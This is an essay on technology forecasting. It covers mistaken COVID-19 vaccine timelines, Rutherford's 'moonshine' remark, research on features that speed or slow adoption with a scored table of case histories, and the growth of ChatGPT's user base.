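Thompson (2020), in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, listed the obstacles to a quick COVID-19 vaccine. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are approved. Vaccine factories usually take about five years to build, and the Food and Drug Administration typically takes a year to review trial results. Vijay Samant, who had run vaccine manufacturing at Merck, called the production task "insurmountable". Robert van Exan, a cell biologist with decades in the industry, expected no approval before 2021 or 2022 and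 thought even that timeline was improbable.

#### Putting numbers on the doubt

The one-in-ten figure describes a single candidate. Using the failure rates in *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, 70 percent of candidates pass the first phase of trials, 31 percent of those pass the second, 58 percent the third, and 85 percent of the rest win approval. Multiplied together, these give about 10.7 percent. But the world needed only one success, as that paper itself noted, and by early July 22 candidates were in human trials. If each had a separate 10.7 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed was

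1 − (1 − 0.107)^22 ≈ 0.92

That is too high, because the chances weren't independent. Most of the leading candidates targeted the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, and if that had been a bad target, they would probably have failed together. The calculation also doesn't predict when a vaccine would arrive. Still, a forecaster who went from "one in ten" for each candidate to "probably no vaccine" made a mistake that could have been avoided without knowing any biology.

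Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when the United States would have distributed enough FDA-approved vaccine for 25 million people. Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020) reported that, as of 25 May, they put the chance at 9 percent by the end of March 2021, 34 percent by the end of September 2021 and 63 percent by the end of March 2022. A week earlier, they had thought the country was slightly more likely than not to still be waiting in April 2022.

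Vaccine makers had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. At two doses each, that was enough for almost 32 million people, two months before the deadline that the superforecasters had given a 9 percent chance of being met.

The size of the miss can be worked out with Good Judgment's own measure, the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and the result, which is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a complete miss scores 2. The May forecast divides the future into four periods with probabilities of 9, 25, 29 and 37 percent, and the first came true:

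0.91² + 0.25² + 0.29² + 0.37² ≈ 1.11

Good Judgment regards anything above 0.6 as confidence in the wrong answer. The company averages the score over every day a question stays open, so later changes of mind would have improved it. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether emergency authorisation counted. The FDA first authorised the vaccines for emergency use and fully approved one of them only in August 2021. Even if only full approval counted, that approval came months before the superforecasters' median date of around the start of 2022.

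These forecasters had done well on other questions about the pandemic. On 4 February, when 25,000 cases had been reported worldwide, they gave a 77 percent chance of more than 100,000 by 20 March, and the number reached 266,000. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that they also scored better than 0.2 (lower is better) on eight of nine questions about when schools, sports and travel would resume. One of their two best scores, 0.007, was for the return of American professional football or baseball. In that forecast they considered the money at stake, the resumption of salary talks and the restart of other professional sports. The review doesn't include a score for the vaccine question.

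Other groups made similar forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for 10 million vaccinated people was 8 September 2021, but the question resolved to 30 January 2021. The site doesn't show when forecasters held that median, so this forecast is weaker evidence than the Good Judgment figures. For *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 28 vaccine experts in June and July 2020. The experts' median guess for when the general public could get a vaccine was September or October 2021, and they gave the first large trial a 40 percent chance of failing. Members of the public guessed August or September, which was slightly closer to the actual date, as every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021.

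Most of these groups started from the same short list of earlier vaccines, so their opinions were not independent. Scott Alexander's warning about ten experts who share one rule of thumb applies here. Not everyone was skeptical. Jacobson (2020), writing on 6 April, found that experts considered a timeline of 12 to 18 months plausible.

#### Eleven months

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
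|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | China publishes the genetic sequence of the virus | 0 |
| 16 March | Moderna's first volunteer gets an injection | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer start their large final trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first result | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 326 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it | 335 |
| 14 December | First vaccinations in the United States outside trials | 338 |

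Pfizer, which had developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, enrolled about 43,500 people. Half got two doses three weeks apart and half got injections of salt water. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who dealt with them knew who had received the vaccine. The researchers counted Covid-19 cases that began at least a week after the second dose, and found 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the other. The two groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people had almost the same result.

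Twelve months from Fauci's estimate would have been about March 2021, so the vaccine arrived before the promoters' earliest date. Oxford's vaccine, which didn't use mRNA, took longer than its researchers had suggested. They had said in April that it could be ready for emergency use by September, but Britain authorised it on 30 December.

#### How the developers saved the time

Much of the work came before the pandemic. Choosing which part of a virus to target and testing it in animals can take five or six years, according to Gavi's *How did scientists manage to develop safe COVID-19 vaccines*. This time some developers chose the target within hours of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American government scientists had studied SARS and MERS, diseases caused by related viruses, and had learned to lock the spike protein into the shape it has before it attaches to a cell, which makes a better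 vaccine. Ball's *The lightning-fast quest for COVID vaccines* quotes the immunologist Akiko Iwasaki as saying that the RNA technology would not have been ready five years earlier. It was true in April 2020 that the technology had never produced a working vaccine, but it had only just matured.

Developers then overlapped steps that they would normally take one after another. A company usually waits for the results of one phase before it pays for the next, because most candidates fail and each phase costs more than the last. Running steps side by side removes the waiting and brings the total time closer to the length of the longest step. GAO found that companies combined phases or ran them at the same time, and did some animal studies during human trials. Companies still ran the early safety tests, and each one gathered data from a small group before starting its large trial.

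The third way companies saved time was by starting large-scale production during the trials. They had doses ready on the day of authorisation, but would have had to destroy them if the vaccine had failed. Governments took on much of that risk. By the end of 2020 the United States had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Pfizer refused American development money, but the government had promised to buy its first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine worked. mRNA vaccines were also quicker to make, because manufacturers produce mRNA with enzymes and don't need to grow a virus in eggs or cells.

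The last time saving had a grim cause, the high rate of infection. A trial that counts cases ends sooner when more people get sick. With a tenth of the infections, Pfizer would have needed about ten times as many volunteers, or ten times as long, to see 170 cases. The autumn wave in the United States produced that many within weeks. Researchers working on MERS had never had a wave that large.

The FDA also moved quickly. Pfizer applied for emergency use on 20 November, and the review took three weeks. Thompson had expected it to take months at best.

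Most of this was public when the skeptics made their forecasts. Thompson's own article described overlapping phases and quoted Bill Gates on building factories for seven vaccines and using at most two. Hotez said that new technology and enough money might make the difference. In June, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) quoted Steve Roth, one of the superforecasters, who expected a vaccine in mid-2021 despite Fauci's "good chance" of one by the end of 2020. Roth asked, "But what's the real world?", by which he meant how vaccine development normally went.

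The forecasters still deserve some credit for worrying about failure. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, but its large trial in 2021 found an efficacy of only about 48 percent. Events with a 9 percent chance do sometimes happen, but several vaccines succeeded within months, which suggests that the first success wasn't a fluke.

#### The slow parts

The US government aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. UPI (2020) reported that the last official count of the year was 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the target, although the government had distributed 12.4 million doses. Officials blamed snowstorms, holidays and inexperience, according to WHYY's *U.S. likely will miss goal of vaccinating 20 million* (2020). S&P Global reported that by 5 January clinics had used only 4.8 million of 17 million doses. Scientists had developed the vaccine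 faster than its promoters predicted, but the health system was much slower to administer it than they predicted. The delay was short, and by April Americans were getting more than 3 million doses a day.

Progress with mRNA has been much slower since then. In the five years after the first authorisation, the FDA approved only one mRNA product for anything other than Covid-19, Moderna's 2024 vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV. That vaccine sold poorly. Moderna's flu vaccine beat a standard flu shot in a large trial in 2025, but it was still awaiting approval at the end of that year. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million.

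Ball warned in December 2020 that the speed might not carry over to other vaccines, because it had depended on huge funding and on a virus that was fairly easy to target. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, experts ranked poor return on investment as the biggest obstacle to vaccines in general. The pandemic had removed that obstacle only for COVID-19 vaccines.

### The nuclear chain reaction

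On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that breaking down atoms was a "very poor" way to produce energy. He said anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History. He had already told the *Manchester Guardian* in 1923 that he doubted people could tame the atom, according to the newspaper report *The Power of the Atom*.

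Rutherford had good reasons for his remark. He was talking about experiments at his Cambridge laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, more than thirty times the energy of the fastest protons they used. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. The experimenters used more than a million times as much energy as they got out. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in that context.

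Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read the *Times* report in London and was annoyed by it. He thought of using neutrons, which can enter a nucleus without being repelled because they have no charge. If an atom of some element released two neutrons when one neutron split it, those two could split two more atoms, and the process would keep itself going. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934.

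Whether a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split. After n rounds, the reaction has changed by a factor of k^n. In 1,155 rounds, it shrinks to less than a third of its starting size at k = 0.999 and doubles at k = 1.0006. A pile of uranium just short of the threshold therefore produces almost nothing, while a slightly larger one can run until someone stops it. The useful energy from earlier experiments would have shown no upward trend to extrapolate.

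On 2 December 1942, just over nine years after the speech in Leicester, Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, raised k to about 1.0006 in a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field in Chicago. The reactor ran at only half a watt.

Rutherford's forecast did not account for the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory in February 1932, nineteen months before the speech. Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction describes, also thinks the famous remark is a poor guide to what Rutherford believed. The forecast was right about proton beams, and still is, but the broader version that newspapers reported and most readers understood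 was wrong within a decade.

The closest thing to a dated optimistic forecast of nuclear power was H.G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and the first atomic engines go into industrial use in 1953. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954. Szilard read the book the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

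The Chicago reactor only had to show that a chain reaction could sustain itself. Nobody had to buy it, learn to use it or rebuild a factory around it, so the usual reasons for slow adoption didn't apply. The slow part was finding the right element. Szilard spent years on candidates such as beryllium and indium, which don't sustain a reaction, and chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. The reactor ran four years later, with a wartime government paying for most of the work. Producing cheap electricity proved harder for the American utilities that ordered reactors in the 1960s.

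### When an average stops applying

The vaccine skeptics assumed that the next vaccine would take about as long as earlier ones had on average. But an average only reflects the conditions that produced it, and this one included years of waiting for funding, for the results of the previous phase, for a factory and for enough people to fall ill. In 2020, money removed the first three waits and the pandemic removed the fourth. That left the time needed for the science and the trials, which nobody had measured separately because no vaccine had been developed without the waiting.

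Ballmer made a looser version of the same mistake by reasoning from phone prices and market shares when no phone yet worked like a computer. Rutherford's calculation was correct for protons, but the discovery of the neutron had already made it irrelevant. The International Energy Agency's modellers made much the same mistake about solar power.

Promoters also often argue that conditions have changed, so the argument can mislead. As Thompson pointed out in 2020, researchers have had money and an urgent need for an HIV vaccine for nearly 40 years, but they have none that works. HIV mutates quickly and hides from the immune system, and money doesn't solve those problems faster. Driverless-car companies also had billions of dollars, but rare events on the road held them back.

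So a forecaster has to divide the old average into its steps and work out which ones the new conditions shorten. Forecasters could have done this in April 2020 with published information, since Thompson had listed the steps and most of the shortcuts in a single article. They could not have given an exact date, because nobody knew whether the vaccine would work, but they would have seen that four years was the wrong starting point.

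The same check applies to optimistic forecasts. A forecaster in 2021 who expected mRNA vaccines to normally take eleven months would have repeated the skeptics' mistake of relying on past development times. In October 2021 Moderna started its final trial of a vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common infection that can harm babies before birth. There was no emergency, and the researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch a virus that spreads slowly. It took them four years to learn that the vaccine didn't work, as long as the entire development of the mumps vaccine.

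## Features that go with fast or slow adoption

A forecaster who sets aside the historical average still needs some way to tell, before a technology has spread, whether it will be adopted quickly like hybrid corn or slowly like the factory motor. Researchers have looked for features that distinguish the two kinds of technology for more than sixty years. They largely agree on which features matter but know much less about how much each one matters, partly because most of their studies compared people and few compared technologies.

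### Rogers's five attributes

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) set out the standard list of five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt something. He stressed that adoption depends on how potential users see a product, regardless of what experts think of it.

The first review to test the list, by Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein in 1982, found only five usable correlations for relative advantage, all positive, and seven for complexity, six of them negative. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) tested the list again with 58 studies of information technology, such as mobile banking and online tax returns. It averaged the correlations between each attribute and adoption, giving larger studies more weight.

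| Attribute | Meaning | Average correlation with adoption | Correlations averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Better than what it replaces | 0.42 | 32 |
| Compatibility | Fits users' values, experience and needs | 0.43 | 38 |
| Complexity | Hard to understand and use | −0.28 | 51 |
| Trialability | People can test it on a small scale | 0.32 | 11 |
| Observability | Other people can see the results | 0.38 | 11 |

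Based on the squared correlations, relative advantage accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in adoption, and complexity for about 8 percent. In roughly one study in ten, the link between complexity and adoption was absent or reversed.

These correlations are weak evidence about how fast a product will spread, though. Most of the studies asked one group of people about one product, so they can show that people who find mobile banking useful are more likely to use it, for example, but not whether it will spread faster than online tax returns. Many respondents had also already decided whether to use the product, and people tend to think well of what they have chosen. Rogers admitted that most of the earlier research was "postdiction instead of prediction".

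Weigel and colleagues counted stated intentions to adopt as well as actual adoption. *Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption* (2011), a review of consumer research, reports that consumers say they intend to adopt more complex products but actually adopt simpler ones with a clearer advantage. That may help explain why the Picturephone did so much better in its 1964 survey than on sale.

A product's attributes can also change as it spreads. A pocket calculator cost about $250 in 1972 and a similar one cost about $10 a few years later, so a buyer who rejected the first on price might have bought the second. Rogers contrasted calculators with a slow product, home videotape equipment, which had reached only about 3 percent use in eight years. By 1990, roughly two thirds of American homes had a video recorder.

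Rogers and Griliches disagreed about how much adoption depends on profit. Griliches thought that differences in people's attitudes cancel out in the long run, leaving profit as the main cause. Rogers called it "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the only predictors, and suggested that Griliches should have interviewed a Midwestern farmer. He cited studies of hybrid sorghum in Kansas in which compatibility mattered more than profit. The dispute subsided after an economist re-analysed the corn data in 1980 and concluded that profit and compatibility work together.

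### Small units and large ones

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) arranges technologies from "granular" ones such as solar panels, which are small, cheap and easy to multiply, to "lumpy" ones such as nuclear plants, which are large, expensive and hard to divide. It measures how many years each technology took to go from 1 to 50 percent of its market.

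Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but unit cost explained only 22 percent of the variation in speed. The sample was roughly 35 technologies, judging from that fit and its p-value of 0.0047. Wilson and colleagues compared speed with one feature at a time and acknowledge leaving out others, such as profitability. The slowest technology in their sample was the car, which is fairly small and cheap but needed new roads and changed where people lived and worked.

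They also found that granular technologies got cheaper faster as producers gained experience, and that unit size explained about a third of the variation in how fast costs fell. Cheaper units also wore out sooner, which gives owners more frequent chances to switch. Among 350 electricity projects, larger hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants tended to overrun their budgets more, while larger solar and wind farms tended to overrun less because their builders install more of the same unit.

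Building larger units can also cut costs. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger plants accounted for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. But *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* (Wilson 2012) found that units usually grow only after an often long period of experiments with many smaller ones, a stage that American reactor builders cut short in the 1960s.

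Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, tried to explain why experience cuts the cost of some technologies more than others. They sorted technologies by how complex the design is and how much builders must customise it for each site. The study covered 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination* (2020). Engineers can't fully simulate a very complex design or test it in a laboratory, so they have to build and run it to find the problems. If each site is different, part of what they learn at one doesn't apply at the next. Solar panels are simple and much the same everywhere, while a nuclear plant is complex and its builder must also satisfy each country's regulator.

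The explanation is plausible, but researchers still measure complexity and customisation in several different ways. Malhotra and Schmidt themselves call for a classification that others can replicate. Without one, a researcher who already knows that solar got cheap and nuclear didn't could easily classify both to fit the explanation.

### The years before growth starts

Before a technology spreads widely, it goes through a formative phase, in which engineers settle on a design and the first customers try it. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured this phase from the start of regular commercial production until the technology reached 2.5 percent of its potential market. Across 16 technologies, it lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil, to 85 years for stationary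 steam engines.

Technologies that could directly replace something already in use took 17 years on average, against 31 years for those that needed new infrastructure or habits. But the slower group had only six members, and without steam engines its average drops to about 20 years. Even with steam engines included, the difference passed only a lenient statistical test, and Bento and Wilson had sorted the technologies by their own judgment. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Diaz Anadon, 2018) used a different method on 15 technologies and again found that being a ready substitute shortened the phase, more than price or installed capacity did.

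Small units did not get through the formative phase faster. Designing a good washing machine, for example, took 15 years. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the later result on unit cost, which covers the climb from 1 to 50 percent, when factories are already turning out large numbers.

### What firms have to change

*Beyond Computation* (2000), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, examines the cost of reorganising by reviewing work on several hundred large American firms. Firms that spent heavily on computers and let employees make more decisions themselves were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought the computers but kept the old way of working could be worse off than if they had bought nothing.

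Brynjolfsson and Hitt also reported that investors valued a dollar of ordinary equipment at about a dollar, while each dollar of computers was associated with roughly ten dollars of extra stock-market value. They attributed most of the difference to training, new procedures and redesigned jobs, which accountants don't record as assets. If so, the computers cost much less than the changes that came with them. Part of the ten dollars may reflect well-run firms buying more computers, so the cost of those changes is uncertain. Their explanation does fit the history of factory motors, where owners got the large gains only after they had redesigned the building.

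### Seven features to check

Rogers's attributes depend on users' opinions, which a forecaster can learn only by asking them. The research links the speed of adoption to seven features that an outsider can check before a product goes on sale, each given here with a question.

| Feature | Question to answer before launch |
|---|---|
| Works on devices and networks people already have | Do most intended users already own what it needs? |
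| One person can decide to use it | Can someone start without a boss, a colleague or an official agreeing? |
| Cheap to try and to drop | Can a buyer test it for little money and then go back? |
| Small, repeatable units | Will producers turn out thousands of nearly identical copies? |
| Clear gain at first use | Do ordinary users do something better or more cheaply on the first day? |
| Low harm from errors, or approval already given | Is a mistake easy to undo, or has the regulator already agreed? |
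| Little reorganisation needed | Do buyers get most of the gain without changing jobs, buildings or rules? |

A product can spread faster if it runs on existing equipment, as the internet did with telephone lines, because nobody has to spend years building and selling that equipment first. It can also spread faster when one person can decide to adopt it without waiting for others to agree. If a purchase needs approval from five people, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

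When people can try a technology cheaply, they don't have to be convinced beforehand. Iowa farmers learned more about hybrid corn from a test plot than from any advertisement. A cheap trial also makes a technology easy to give up, so it speeds up both adoption and abandonment.

Small units move a producer down the experience curve sooner. A factory that goes from its first unit to its millionth doubles its total output about 20 times, while a builder that goes from its first plant to its hundredth doubles it fewer than seven times. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, the factory's unit cost falls to about 1 percent of its starting level and the builder's to about 23 percent.

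A product that clearly benefits people the first time they use it keeps them using it and gives them something to show their neighbours. The benefit need not be practical. Rogers describes American farmers who paid $30,000 to $70,000 for a tall blue silo, largely because everyone could see it from the road, even though most experts advised against it.

The risk of serious errors slows adoption because it takes a long time to prove that they are rare. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 250 million miles without a death, while a company that sells music players has nothing comparable to prove.

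Firms are slow to reorganise because they wait until the old building or system wears out, or until a manager is willing to confront the staff who prefer it.

The seven features overlap. A cheap gadget is usually also small, harmless and sold to one person, so a high total is not seven separate pieces of evidence.

### Scoring the case histories

The table gives each technology 1 for a feature it had at the date shown, ½ if it partly had the feature or people reasonably disagreed, and 0 otherwise. Each row is scored from the viewpoint of whoever had to put up the money, such as the farmer, phone buyer, utility or vaccine developer.

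| Technology | Existing devices | One decider | Cheap to try | Small units | Clear gain | Low harm | Little reorganising | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, 1935 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Fast |
| Virtual reality headsets, 2016 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Stalled |
| iPhone, early 2007 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5½ | Fast |
| Solar panels, 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5½ | Fast |
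| Google Glass, 2013 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5½ | Failed |
| 3D television, 2010 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5½ | Sold, then dropped |
| Segway, 2001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 5 | Failed |
| A motor on every factory machine, 1900 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 3½ | Slow |
| AI in place of radiologists, 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2½ | Has not happened |
| Nuclear power plants, 1970 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2 | Stalled in the US |
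| mRNA vaccine for Covid-19, April 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2 | Fast |
| Driverless taxis, 2018 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Slow |
| Wartime nuclear programme, 1942 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fast |

Many of these scores are debatable, and a second scorer could easily move a row by a point. The iPhone gets ½ for a clear gain because in early 2007 people disagreed about whether a phone without a keyboard was an improvement. Solar panels get the same score because they needed subsidies in most places. AI that reads scans gets ½ because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

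Changing a technology's score by one point wouldn't change the overall pattern much. Of the six technologies that scored below 4, four were slow or stalled, and a government was paying for the other two. Of the seven that scored 5 or more, three spread fast and four didn't last or stalled. A low score therefore predicts slow adoption better than a high score predicts fast adoption. The iPhone and Google Glass, for example, have identical scores on every feature.

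This makes sense because the features remove obstacles but don't make anyone want the product. In Griliches's S-curve, they mostly raise the speed, b, while the ceiling, K, depends on how many people find the product worth having.

### Segway, Google Glass and 3D television

Inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled electric vehicle for a standing rider, in December 2001 at a price of about $5,000. He told *Time* it would do to the car what the car had done to the horse and buggy. The company built a factory that could make 40,000 a month. By 2006, when it recalled every Segway to fix a fault, it had sold about 23,500. It stopped production in 2020 after making about 140,000.

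A Segway needed only a pavement and a wall socket, and one person could decide to buy it. But it offered little to people who could walk for free or buy a bicycle for a tenth of the price. In 2017 the company Bird began renting electric scooters by the minute in Santa Monica, California, and riders took 10 million trips within about a year. A scooter does roughly what a Segway does, and the biggest difference was that a first ride cost a few dollars. Bird still went bankrupt in 2023, because it had many riders but didn't make a profit.

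Google Glass put a small display and a camera on a spectacle frame. Google sold it to selected buyers for $1,500 from 2013, opened sales to the American public in 2014, and withdrew it in January 2015. Some people objected that they couldn't tell whether a wearer nearby was filming them. A forecaster could now change the score for "one person can decide" to 0 because bystanders have a say too, which would make the list look more accurate. There was some basis for doing this in advance, since a Seattle bar banned the glasses in March 2013, before Google had delivered them to buyers. But most forecasters would not have counted bystanders until they complained. Meta's smart glasses later sold well despite having a camera, though they cost less and look ordinary.

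3D television failed differently. In 2010, after the film *Avatar* filled cinemas, the research firm DisplaySearch forecast that manufacturers would ship about 90 million 3D sets a year by 2014. They shipped about 41 million in 2012. That was extremely fast adoption by the usual measure, but buyers were mostly choosing a good new television that happened to include 3D, and few of them kept putting on the glasses. ESPN closed its 3D sports channel in 2013, and LG and Sony, the last large manufacturers to offer the feature, dropped it in 2017.

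3D television and virtual reality both impressed people at first use, which satisfies the fifth feature, but most people then stopped using them. The better question is the one Palmer Luckey raised about headsets, whether people keep coming back. Companies often know from test users before launch how many do, but they rarely publish the figure. Adding this question now would fit the list to these cases, so only new cases can show whether it helps.

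### When a government pays

Governments paid to remove specific obstacles to the two fast technologies with low scores. The US government backed several Covid-19 vaccines and bore much of the cost of failure. It also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over harm, which removed another common reason for caution.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, used much the same methods. The government spent about $2 billion, mostly on factories, and paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. The chemical company DuPont agreed to build the plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government covered its liability. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, two years and seven months after the Chicago reactor first ran.

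Bento and Wilson found the same effect in their data. Catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power had formative phases of 4, 7 and 13 years, compared with the average of 22. They linked this to the Second World War, when military customers cared little about price and firms shared their patents. Governments may also have picked technologies that were already close to working, in which case some of the speed attributed to government money would have come anyway.

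Public funding for a machine doesn't ensure that people will want it at a price that covers its cost. The British and French governments paid to develop Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Airlines took options on more than 70 in the 1960s and then dropped nearly all of them. The manufacturers built 20, of which only 14 entered service, with the two countries' national airlines.

Whether a technology keeps spreading after subsidies end depends partly on unit size. Governments, especially Germany's, subsidised solar panels for years, and factories gained enough experience to make them cheaply, so panels in sunny places now sell without subsidies. American nuclear reactors, which are much larger, became more expensive until utilities couldn't afford them. Wilson and colleagues point out that nuclear power spread despite rising costs because of strong government support. When a government subsidises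 a technology, forecasters should therefore find out which obstacle the money is meant to remove and whether that obstacle will return when the money runs out.

### Hindsight, and how to test the list fairly

Anyone who scores the iPhone today knows it succeeded, which makes it hard to remember how doubtful the gain looked in 2007, even for someone trying to be fair. The energy studies have the same problem, because the researchers already knew which technologies had spread slowly when they sorted them into ready substitutes and others.

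The list could also fit the past by luck. Tornatzky and Klein counted 30 attributes that researchers had proposed by 1982. There are about two million ways to choose seven features from 30, and some of those lists would sort 13 cases neatly by chance. The seven here have some independent support from the studies, but 13 cases are far too few to estimate how much weight each should get.

Nearly everyone has also heard of the 13 technologies, including the failures. Rogers quotes an estimate from the US Department of Commerce that 90 percent of new products fail within four years. Most new products are small, cheap and harmless, and one person can buy them, so they would score 6 or 7. A forecaster who took such a score as a sign of success would be wrong most of the time.

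Rogers described a better design, in which researchers measure the attributes first and the rate of adoption later. He mentions Ostlund, who in 1974 collected people's ratings of new consumer products before they went on sale and used them to predict adoption. A fair test of the seven features would start with every new product at a given trade show, or every technology on one year's Gartner chart, so that nobody could leave out the forgettable ones. Several people would independently score each one and publish the scores. Five years later, someone else would record what share of the intended users had adopted each one and how many still used it.

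The number of technologies needed depends on how strong the link is. For a correlation r, a standard formula gives the sample that has an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold:

n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

The 22 percent of the variation that Wilson and colleagues explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, which would take about 33 technologies to detect. Scores made in advance would probably predict less well, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 technologies. Estimating a separate weight for each feature would take even more.

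The scorers' forecasts would also have to be more accurate than two simple baselines. One gives every product the same chance of success, based on how often earlier products succeeded. The other extends the first year's sales without using the features. Even if forecasts based on the features were no more accurate than those based on early sales, they would still be useful in the months before there are any sales.

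## How fast generative AI has spread

OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT, which the company released on 30 November 2022. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that most people in a staff poll expected 10,000 to 50,000 users. Other employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to a tweet by OpenAI's president.

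This is an odd failure of the slower-than-hype rule, because the people who guessed too low were the promoters. They knew the product's faults. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, told *The Verge* that it couldn't even do arithmetic, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told *Forbes* that none of the staff had been "that enamored by it", as Willison (2025) recalls. They were also used to the technology, since OpenAI had been selling developers access to its earlier language models since 2020. The main change in November 2022 was that anyone with a web browser could type a question and get a fluent answer for free, and the staff had learned little from testing the model about how many people would want to use it.

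### Counting ChatGPT's users

Two months later, Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. That was an estimate by the investment bank UBS, based on data from Similarweb. Similarweb has no access to OpenAI's records and estimates web traffic partly from people who have installed certain browser extensions. At about the same time, two people who knew the real figures told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought that number much more reliable.

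ChatGPT's growth record was also doubtful. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced it to a UBS analyst who had said only that the bank couldn't remember an app growing so quickly. In 2016 the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads overstate the number of users, and the game had months of publicity before its release. Korzekwa found no news articles about ChatGPT before its launch. In July 2023 Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, beat both with 100 million sign-ups in five days, mainly because people could join with their Instagram accounts.

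OpenAI has since published its own count of weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number at 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). CTV News reports 900 million in late February 2026. ChatGPT passed a billion in August, and OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

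Between late 2023 and October 2025, the number of weekly ChatGPT users doubled about every eight months. Since then it has grown by half in a year, a rate that would double it in about 20 months. In both periods, ChatGPT gained roughly 30 to 35 million weekly users a month. An S-curve rises steadily near its middle, so ChatGPT may be approaching half its maximum number of weekly users. The steady gains could also come from a change in counting, because OpenAI called the latest figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include other products.

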